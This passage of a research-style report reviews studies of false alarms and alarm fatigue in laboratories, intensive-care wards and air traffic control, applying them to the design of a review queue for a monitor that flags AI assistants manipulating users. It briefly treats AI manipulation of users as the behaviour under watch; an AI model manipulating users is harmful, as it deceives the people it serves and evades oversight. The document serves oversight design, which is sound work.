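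Participants also did worse than the lights alone. In the two groups with the better systems, anyone who always obeyed the light would have had a d′ of 3.03. People who had both the light and the picture reached 2.05 in their first block with lights and 2.39 in their second. They gave too little weight to the system even when it was usually right.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance. When 90% of alarms were false, their participants still left nearly all the green lights alone, and 98% of those green lights were correct. But the groups with the lowest PPV also had the highest NPV, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not design it to. The more direct tests favour Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's result.

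Reliance matters less for safety staff, who see only flagged material, than for people who also see unflagged material, such as users who receive flags during a chat.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

A study of cockpit alerts, also from 2007, gives some support to lenient thresholds. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying. A small display in the corner showed other aircraft, with a new one every ten seconds, and an automated alert warned of any it predicted would come within three miles. For twelve pilots, the alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. For another twelve, it had a lower threshold and made four false alarms for every miss. The two versions were about equally sensitive.

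The pilots who received more false alarms did better at both tasks. They distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They showed a mild cry-wolf effect, responding about a second more slowly in some conditions but not significantly more slowly overall.

A likely reason is that pilots whose alarm misses conflicts have to keep looking at the traffic display even when the alarm is silent. Each look takes attention from flying, whereas a false alarm takes attention only when it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe also suggest that the slower responses gave conflicts time to develop, which made them easier to judge, but they could not fully explain such a large improvement in accuracy.

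In an online experiment described by Nautilus, people also stopped trusting the absence of an alarm. Over ten rounds, participants received seasonal weather forecasts and decided how many points to spend on protection. When forecasts often raised false alarms, people spent less than they did with more accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people spent more regardless of the forecast, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

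However, the flight experiment is a poor guide to rare events. About half of the aircraft were on conflicting courses, so most alerts were true in both groups, roughly 78% with the higher threshold and 70% with the lower. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about much lower thresholds and about systems with a PPV well below 50%, where the cry-wolf effect might be stronger.

The explanation also assumes that people watch the raw data themselves. Reviewers don't normally read unflagged conversations, so a missed manipulation harms the user unnoticed and takes none of the reviewers' attention. For the monitor with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 2.50, only about one unflagged conversation in 3,200 is manipulative, and a reviewer could not find it by browsing unflagged conversations between flags. The reason to avoid misses in a manipulation monitor therefore has to be the harm to users.

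False alarms did more harm in experiments on road hazards. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound sped up detection by about 400 milliseconds even when it was only 80% reliable, as long as its errors were in timing. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the sound gave no benefit at any reliability. Hazards were more common in one experiment than in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

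### Checking an alarm against raw data

Reviewers can open a flagged conversation and read it. Manzey and colleagues gave their participants a similar option in three further experiments with the chemical plant. A "check" button showed a picture of the heat distribution in the container, which always gave the right answer. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not work on the supply orders.

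| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Commonest response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Not possible | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with a third task added | Ignore it |

The researchers had expected people to check most often at a PPV of 50%, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and to ignore most alarms at 10%. In the second experiment, participants instead checked almost all the alarms at low PPVs, and nobody in those groups ignored 90% of them. They also made better decisions than people with more reliable alarms. At a PPV of 10%, they handled 98% of alarms correctly, compared with 87% at a PPV of 90%, where many participants acted without checking.

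People were evidently willing to take a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, even though either mistake lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses feel more serious. Being wrong may also feel more forgivable after following a machine's advice than after ignoring it.

Checking alarms left participants less time for other work. In the groups with PPVs of 50% or less, participants completed about 61 supply orders on average, 19% fewer than the 75 completed in the first experiment, where participants could not check. They spent most of the lost time confirming that nothing was wrong.

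Making each check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, participants had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, so each check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment had a much larger effect. In the group with a PPV of 10%, people ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 30%, most people still checked.

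These results count against Axelsson's view that people would distrust the alarms even if there were few enough to handle. Participants investigated alarms when they had time, even though nine in ten were false, and stopped when other work took up that time. For a review team, this suggests that a low PPV does the most damage when there are more alarms than reviewers can check, or when reviewers have other duties that their managers also count.

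The comparison is limited because participants could check an alarm in seconds and know whether it was real, whereas a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a long conversation and still be unsure whether the assistant manipulated anyone. Also, every group's alarm had a PPV of at least 10%, but a lenient manipulation monitor's PPV could easily be lower.

### Missing rare targets

A reviewer who opens every flag can still miss manipulation. In visual-search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs even when there is no alarm for people to distrust.

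In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, partly transparent objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up the search sooner when tools were rare.

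Some of these misses may happen because people get used to pressing "no" after a long run of pictures without a target, and press it just before they notice the object. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let participants correct their previous answer and found that most of the effect disappeared. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with more complex, baggage-like pictures found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button would be easy to add to a review queue, but it would not help a reviewer who never noticed the manipulation.

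The effect also occurs in trained people. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 recruits at the end of their training, who detected a larger share of the threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

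Wolfe and his colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a stricter threshold for saying that a target is present, rather than to a loss of sensitivity. Under the textbook rule, the threshold should become stricter when targets become rarer and the harm from each kind of error stays the same. But radiologists and screeners may become stricter than the harm from a missed cancer or weapon would justify.

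Reviewers read only flagged conversations, so the prevalence they encounter is the PPV, not the base rate. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 1.72 to 2.50 would increase the share of queued conversations that are manipulative from 2% to 10%. If reading transcripts resembles searching pictures, reviewers would then recognise a larger share of the true flags they open, although the monitor would send them fewer true flags. The miss rates from picture searches are not reliable estimates for transcript review, because finding a drill in a cluttered picture is a very different task from judging whether an argument is honest.

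### From students in short tasks to professional reviewers

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned people to alarm systems with identical hit and false-alarm rates, changed only the base rate, and saw large differences in behaviour after a few hundred containers. Bad management or months of night shifts could not explain why participants with a PPV of 10% ignored alarms. If a company's reviewers dismiss most flags, it should therefore look at the PPV and the workload before blaming the reviewers.

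The size of the effect is much less certain. The plant experiments penalized a miss no more than a false alarm, which probably encouraged people to ignore alarms. But responding took only a click or two, which probably encouraged them to comply. Real reviewers may have to write up a case, contact a client or take a system offline, and they know that a miss could hurt someone. These differences would have opposite effects on how often reviewers respond, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

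The experiments also gave participants feedback. Wiczorek's participants learned after every grid whether they had been right, and Manzey's practised with a buzzer. But a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag will often never find out. The reviewer then counts it as another false flag, thinks the monitor is less reliable than it is, and has more reason to dismiss the next one. Short experiments with accurate feedback may understate how far this distrust can grow.

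True cases also come much further apart in review work than in the laboratory. At a PPV of 2% and ten minutes a flag, a reviewer would read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one. Experiments in which students see a bad container every few minutes provide little evidence about how people respond to such long waits. The mammography study came closer to ordinary work because it planted known cases among real ones and measured what experts did when they were not expecting a test. An operator could do the same with transcripts if several careful readers first agreed which of the planted conversations were manipulative.

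## Observations of alarms in hospitals

Nurses, unlike volunteers in an experiment, work among alarms for years. On some wards only about one alarm in a hundred needs any action, and a patient may die if a nurse ignores that one. Their work is therefore closer than a laboratory task to that of a review team watching for rare manipulation. But researchers on a ward usually can't control the alarms, patients or staffing, so it is hard to tell why a nurse responded slowly.

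### False alarms in five intensive-care units

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors, which track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 also made a sound, a rate of 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

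Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances, all of which the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. They compared the heart tracings with other signals, such as blood pressure, and with the patients' records. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. They judged 88.8% of all 12,671 alarms false, but the share varied widely by alarm type.

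| Alarm | What it reports | Alarms checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic electrical activity in place of a heartbeat | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | A run of beats from the lower chambers at an ordinary speed | 4,361 | 94.8% |
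| Ventricular bradycardia | A run of slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |

The PPV ranged from about 3% to 68% on the same machines. A nurse who treated every alarm as 89% likely to be false would badly underestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm was real. A manipulation monitor's PPV may vary as much between tactics, in which case reviewers would need a PPV for each tactic rather than one for the whole queue.

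One patient produced 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. The signal from this patient's limb electrodes was weak, so the monitor kept registering a slow or absent heartbeat, although a chest electrode showed the beats clearly. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false, so the overall result does not depend on this patient.

Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Over six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for a persistent irregular rhythm, about 211 alarms an hour in all. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the rhythm alarm, but changed neither setting. A manipulation monitor could produce a similar flood of alarms if its threshold were just below the usual score of a harmless service, such as a bereavement helpline whose conversations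 are always emotional.

### True alarms that need no treatment

Some alarms were correct but required no action from the nurse. Ventricular tachycardia can kill, but the treatment guideline that Drew and colleagues cite recommends drugs in hospital only if an episode lasts at least 30 seconds. They confirmed 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and an implanted device ended each episode without help. Of the other 168 alarms, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

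The ventricular tachycardia alarm had a PPV of 13% when judged on accuracy, but only 12 of about 3,500 alarms, or roughly one in 300, were for episodes long enough to treat (30 seconds or more). The count of 3,500 excludes the 334 true alarms from the patient with the implant.

Delaying the alarm would remove many of the alarms for brief episodes. But all 12 long episodes were life-threatening emergencies, and five of the six patients who had them died, so Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay too extreme. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept those for the 25 episodes that the hospital's heart-rhythm specialist wanted to know about.

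The guideline recommends no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm. Hu (2019) reports in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* that colleagues searched patients' charts for any response to the true alarms of this type and found none. The hospital has since turned the alarm into a silent message.

Manipulation monitors will raise flags of this kind too. A monitor may correctly flag a restaurant recommendation as pushy even though the reviewer is right to do nothing about it. A more accurate monitor would still raise that flag, so to remove it the operator has to decide which manipulation is worth a reviewer's time and keep the rest out of the queue. To understand how the queue looks to reviewers, the operator should also count the share of flags that lead to action, which may be far lower than the share that are true.

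Drew and colleagues thought it unsurprising that staff ignore alarms when only one in ten is true. They could not test this with their data, because they recorded the monitors' activity but not the nurses' responses.

### Nurses on video in Philadelphia

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put cameras in patients' rooms to measure how nurses responded to alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the child's condition, and actionable if it also led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a child's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward the figures were 39% and 1%.

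They then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The clock stopped when the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. For each alarm, they counted how many nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response (minutes) | Ward: modelled response (minutes) | Ward: half answered within (minutes) | Ward: three-quarters answered within (minutes) |
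|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest groups. The raw observations in the last two columns show a more mixed pattern. For the ward children with the most alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than for the children with the fewest, but left a quarter for almost an hour. They seem to have answered some alarms at the usual speed and put off others, whereas all their responses should have slowed if the noise had simply dulled their attention. However, this group contains only 58 alarms, which may come from one or two children, because only about one patient in 20 had an alarm rate that high.

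Bonafide, Lin and colleagues wrote that alarm fatigue could explain their findings, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. They had also approached the nurses of the patients with the most alarms first. They knew of only one other study that linked alarm exposure to response time. In that study, of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, nurses responded more slowly to the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

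Bonafide and another group of colleagues filmed again between July 2014 and November 2015, following 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. With more data, the researchers could examine many influences on response time together. They found that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect, contrary to the main finding of 2015.

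Response times did vary with other circumstances. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other conditions. They took 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 if not. Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes, and the rest took 8.8. Responses took 11.7 minutes when a relative was in the room and 6.3 when none was. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, responses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift.

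### Desensitised nurses or good judges

Nurses may respond slowly to alarms because they have become desensitised, and so respond late even to critical ones, or because they correctly judge which alarms can wait. A hospital would want to reduce the desensitisation but protect the good judgement.

Nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which is the best evidence that they judged alarms well. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate whether an alarm signals a threat to life. Nurses responded more slowly when relatives were present, which fits this account because a parent at the bedside can call for help if the child looks ill.

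The figure for actionable alarms is less conclusive than it seems. An average over at most 50 alarms could include a dangerous delay. The definition may also have made the nurses look better than they were. In 2015 an alarm counted as actionable if staff intervened, or if the researchers decided afterwards that they should have. If the same definition applied in 2017, a nurse who arrived at once and gave oxygen would have made the alarm actionable. A nurse who arrived ten minutes later might have found that the child had recovered, and the researchers might have classed the alarm as nonactionable. Fast responses would therefore be correlated with actionable alarms to some extent even if the nurses had no skill.

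The effect of experience fits both explanations. Nurses with more than a year in the job may be slower because they have learned which alarms can wait, or because a year of useless alarms has made them less responsive. Comparing new and experienced nurses on the actionable alarms alone would help show which is right, but 50 alarms among 38 nurses are too few for that comparison.

The absence of a two-hour effect in the 2017 result is evidence against fatigue that sets in within a shift because of recent false alarms, but it is little evidence against distrust that builds up over months. The filmed children set off about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse would hear thousands in a few weeks and learn that almost none mattered, and another 80 in an afternoon would hardly change that opinion.

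In a Dutch study, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) monitored ten premature babies in private rooms for 2,369 hours, using a camera that photographed the door every five seconds. The equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms, all of which also went to devices that the nurses carried. When no nurse was already in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms.

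That figure may reflect short alarms and nurses' judgement rather than severe alarm fatigue. Half of the alarms for low blood oxygen, the most common type, ended within ten seconds, before most nurses could have reached the room. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. They were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for a ventilator problem. Nurses were also more likely to respond to alarms for infants with a serious infection or a brain haemorrhage than for those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms rarely needed action. In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses called critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. Others first checked the handheld device and considered what they knew about the infant.

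Joshi and colleagues did not include the number of earlier alarms in their statistical model, so they did not test for fatigue directly. Their figures for individual infants show no simple relation between the number of alarms and how often nurses came quickly. Nurses came within 90 seconds for 8% of the 75 alarms from the infant with the fewest, and for 16% of the 1,284 alarms from another infant. Ten infants are too few to rule out a relation, but nurses clearly chose which alarms to answer by patient and alarm type.

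Nurses can choose well which alarms to answer partly because they already know the patient, whereas a reviewer usually has no prior knowledge of a flagged conversation. A score alone gives the reviewer little basis for choosing, so a review team might do much worse than a ward with the same positive predictive value (PPV). The reviewer could choose better if the flag included the suspected tactic, the operator's instructions and any earlier confirmed flags from the same service.

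### Recent studies in Sweden and Germany

Newer research also suggests that nurses prioritise the most urgent alarms when they are busy. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical, from causes such as a loose sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm at the monitor and 132 seconds for a low-severity one.

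Both times rose with the number of alarms per hour. Johansson and colleagues estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient, though. Staff also have less reason to hurry to low-severity alarms, which stop if the patient's readings return to normal. The researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones or measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

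They also interviewed 20 staff, who disagreed about whether constant alarms delayed responses. Some thought they did, and one nurse compared the monitors to the boy who cried wolf. Others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most severe alarms, as the timings suggest. Several said that because the whole team shared responsibility for the alarms, a physician or an assistant might leave one for somebody else. Reviewers who share a queue could do the same with a difficult flag.

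Much other recent work relies on questionnaires. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) compared German nurses who worked more than eight days a month with those who worked fewer, and found no significant difference in their alarm fatigue scores. With 70 participants, it could have missed a moderate difference. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, cites research in which at least three-quarters of intensive-care nurses had stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms. That is a good reason to reduce alarms, but nurses' stress levels may not show whether they still respond to alarms promptly.

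### Workload, illness and the number of alarms

None of these studies can isolate the effect of false alarms, because patients with many alarms differ from patients with few. Sinno, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, examined the records of 3,205 intensive-care patients in Berlin, who had a median of 119 alarms a day. Patients with a blood-pressure sensor inside an artery had more than four times the odds of an above-average alarm count, after adjustment for other characteristics. Ventilation, heart failure and chronic kidney failure also raised the odds.

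How sick patients are can distort the comparison between alarm counts and response times in either direction. Very sick patients have the most alarms, and if nurses respond faster to them, a real fatigue effect may not show up in the data. But a nurse may also have checked a very sick patient thoroughly five minutes earlier, and so have good reason not to return for the next alarm. The researcher would then see many alarms and a slow response even though the nurse was not fatigued.

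The effect of workload is just as hard to remove. On a busy afternoon, nurses have more patients, more alarms and less time for each, so they would respond more slowly even if every alarm were true. Nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two, but this could reflect spare time, a shorter walk or sicker patients, as well as fewer alarms.

Slow responses can even cause alarms. A loose sensor keeps triggering nonactionable alarms until someone reattaches it, so they accumulate in the patient's record when the nurse is slow to respond. A nurse who was slow all day for some other reason would then appear in the data to have been slowed by false alarms. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that one hospital team cut alarms by more than 70% without any improvement in response time, as we would expect if something other than the number of alarms had been causing the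 delay.

Larger samples would help, but filming is expensive. In *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) estimated that each hour of video costs more than $300, a figure cited by Joshi and colleagues. At that price, the 551 hours in Philadelphia would cost about $165,000 and yield 50 actionable alarms. Collecting 500 would cost more than $1.6 million. A company that reviews AI conversations could get better evidence for much less. Its software can log when a reviewer opens each flag, how long they read it and what they decide. The company can also distribute flags at random, so that busy and idle reviewers receive equally serious ones.

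### Overridden medication alerts

Doctors also receive warnings, usually on screen when they prescribe a drug, and they override most of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020, of which physicians overrode 92.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

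Physicians who override an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason physicians gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If these reasons were sincere, most of the physicians who overrode an alert had accepted its advice and kept the prescription, but some may have just picked the reason that was quickest to select.

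Many other overrides are probably correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant when checked against medical records. The study's 20 drugs were chosen because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the share among all alerts may well be higher.

A high override rate does not show whether physicians are choosing well. Suppose 70 of 1,000 alerts are relevant and physicians accept 70. They may have accepted exactly the relevant ones. But if they chose at random, as in the probability matching seen in laboratory experiments, they would have caught only about five relevant alerts and missed 65. The override rate is 93% in both cases. The same problem arises when a review team dismisses 90% of its flags and 90% are false. To find out how well the team chose, someone has to reread a sample of the dismissed flags without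 knowing what the first reviewer decided.

### Deaths linked to alarms

Patients have died after hospital staff failed to respond to alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which a patient's monitor raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The US government's Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

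The agency treated the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of fatigue. That is plausible, but nurses who were out of earshot would not remember the alarms either, and nurses who had heard many alarms that day might not remember these ones. An investigator who arrives afterwards can establish that the alarms sounded and that no one came, but it is much harder to establish why no one came.

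Sinno and colleagues cite 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, reported for 2009 to 2012 by the Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals. The count is certainly incomplete, because it includes an incident only if somebody recognises an alarm's role in it and reports it. It also covers more than fatigue, since staff may have switched an alarm off, set its limits wrongly or been unable to hear it.

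No one can convert the 98 incidents into a rate either, because no one knows how many alarms across the country were true, or how many of those went unanswered. The five units in San Francisco alone produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month. Hospitals are far more likely to investigate a missed alarm when the patient dies than when the patient recovers unaided, so the 80 deaths do not mean that four in five missed alarms are fatal. Reports of missed manipulation would be even less complete, because a user whom an AI system has manipulated may never realise it.

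## Observations of alerts in air traffic control and the cockpit

Air traffic controllers, like nurses, work with false alerts for years. A controller follows the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar display and instructs their pilots by radio. Software projects the aircraft's paths a short way ahead and raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two of them will come closer than the rules allow, which is called a loss of separation. In the main US study of how controllers respond to these alerts, almost half were false, yet the researchers found no cry-wolf effect.

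### False conflict alerts at five US centres

By 2009 some people had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for the effect in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), using records of 495 conflict alerts and the aircraft tracks around them. They judged 45% of the alerts false overall, and between 28% and 58% at individual centres. The positive predictive value (PPV) therefore ranged from 42% to 72% across centres.

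In the companion paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to study 497 alerts at five facilities. They counted an alert as true if it warned of a pending loss of separation. They could not use an actual loss as the test, because a controller who responds well prevents it. They counted a visible change in an aircraft's path as a response, and noted how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

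False alerts did not appear to have taught controllers to ignore the system. The centres with the most false alerts had more nonresponses, but the researchers found no evidence that these were to true alerts. Controllers there responded to true alerts no more slowly than controllers elsewhere, and losses of separation were no more common.

Nonresponses can rise without any cry-wolf effect. For example, two centres might each have 100 alerts, with controllers who act on every true alert and no false one. If 28 alerts are false at the first centre and 58 at the second, the second has about twice as many unanswered alerts, although its controllers respond just as well.

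Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, but they did so less reliably when the geometry of the conflict was hard to picture. For those pairs of aircraft, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received. This is the least reassuring of their results, because an alert is most useful when the controller has not already seen the conflict.

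The study is good evidence about controllers whose alerts are true about half the time, but it covers no centre with a PPV below 42%, so we can learn little from it about a reviewer whose flags are 90% false. The controllers' behaviour is what we would expect from the laboratory results, since the volunteers tested by Getty and colleagues still mostly responded quickly at a PPV of 39%. The study also compares only five centres, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

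### Unanswered alerts in the FAA analysis

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, began analyzing safety alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers appeared to have missed an alert or responded badly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) covers conflict alerts and low-altitude alerts, which warn that an aircraft is about to fly too close to the ground or an obstacle. Analysts listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after. They counted any relevant message as a response, from a turn instruction to a remark about nearby traffic.

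En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports, and terminal controllers handle them near airports. Both groups left many alerts unanswered.

| Alert | Alerts checked for a response | No response | Too brief for a response to matter | Aircraft on special flights | Estimated share that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 31% | 52% | 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 44% | 36% | 43% | 81% |
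| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 7% | 85% | 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 61% | 53% | 13% | 87% |

On most of the special flights, the pilots had agreed their actions with controllers beforehand. Military aircraft in formation, for example, fly so close together that they can keep an alert active for much of the flight. The alert is correct according to its settings, but the controller doesn't need to act.

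Other alerts ended before a response could have had any effect. A controller needs about 11 seconds to give an instruction and hear the pilot's reply, and an aircraft preparing to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and begin to climb. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore treated alerts shorter than about 20 seconds as nuisances if no error followed, since either the controller had already solved the problem or it had gone away on its own.

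When controllers responded to a conflict, they usually did so before the alert began, as happened for 67% of the 394 aircraft that received a response. The last column of the table adds these early responses to the unanswered alerts. For en-route conflicts, 62% of alerts had no response, and applying the 67% to the remaining 38% adds 25 percentage points, for a total of 87%.

That total mixes several kinds of alert, so it doesn't contradict the 45% that Wickens and colleagues judged false. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) distinguish true false alarms, where the software raises an alert although its threshold has not been reached, from nuisance alarms, where the threshold has been reached but no response is needed. A controller who has just told a pilot to turn may receive an alert before the software detects the turn. This alert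 may count as true because the danger was real, but it adds nothing to what the controller knows. Controllers cannot record in current systems that they have already dealt with a conflict.

For these reasons, a high rate of nonresponse is not evidence of fatigue. It is not evidence of good judgement either, because the recording shows no response whether a controller studied the alert and correctly decided to do nothing or never noticed it. Allendoerfer and colleagues list failing to see or hear the alert among the possible reasons for nonresponse, yet they count every unanswered alert as a nuisance. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) go further in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, describing the same shares simply as unnecessary alerts.

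They justify this by noting that none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft safely separated. But if one conflict alert in 500 led to an error, a sample of that size would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing none. At that rate, the 36,705 conflict alerts that the participating facilities recorded, mostly within a week, would have included more than 70 errors. The sample is reassuring about ordinary alerts but too small to rule out the rare failures that prompted the study.

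Slow responses were just as ambiguous. When a controller's first response came after a conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic warning and 88 seconds for an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, because a new course can create new conflicts. On a hospital ward, a researcher might take such delays as a sign of alarm fatigue.

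Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert software, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Allendoerfer's team feared that controllers would become desensitised, but it took its evidence for that mainly from other fields and acknowledged that its own data did not show the effect on performance. Wickens's team has the better evidence on missed true alerts. Allendoerfer's team also argued that needless alerts interrupt people's work, which would hold even if controllers never missed a true alert.

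Warning early means raising some unnecessary alerts. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other and one will turn away in 12 seconds. Software that looks 40 seconds ahead without knowing about the turn will raise an alert, while software that waits a little longer will not. But waiting leaves less time to prevent a real collision. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes a 2018 field study, which suggested that looking only 30 or 35 seconds ahead might safely reduce nuisance alerts, and an eight-week simulation to test the idea with controllers. A similar trade-off applies to a manipulation monitor that scores each reply as it appears, since a worrying sentence may look harmless once the assistant has finished its explanation.

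### A system with two true alerts in eleven months

Almost every alert was false in one West African system, a situation that the data from the US centres don't cover. In a 2024 Cranfield University study, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in one region's upper airspace from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert involved and whether they were too close. Only two alerts were true, a PPV of about 0.6%.

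A single technical fault caused most of the false alerts. The system combined radar positions with positions broadcast by the aircraft, and when the two disagreed, it could show one aircraft as two. It then raised an alert because the aircraft appeared too close to its own duplicate. This happened 229 times, and another 29 alerts involved two false positions.

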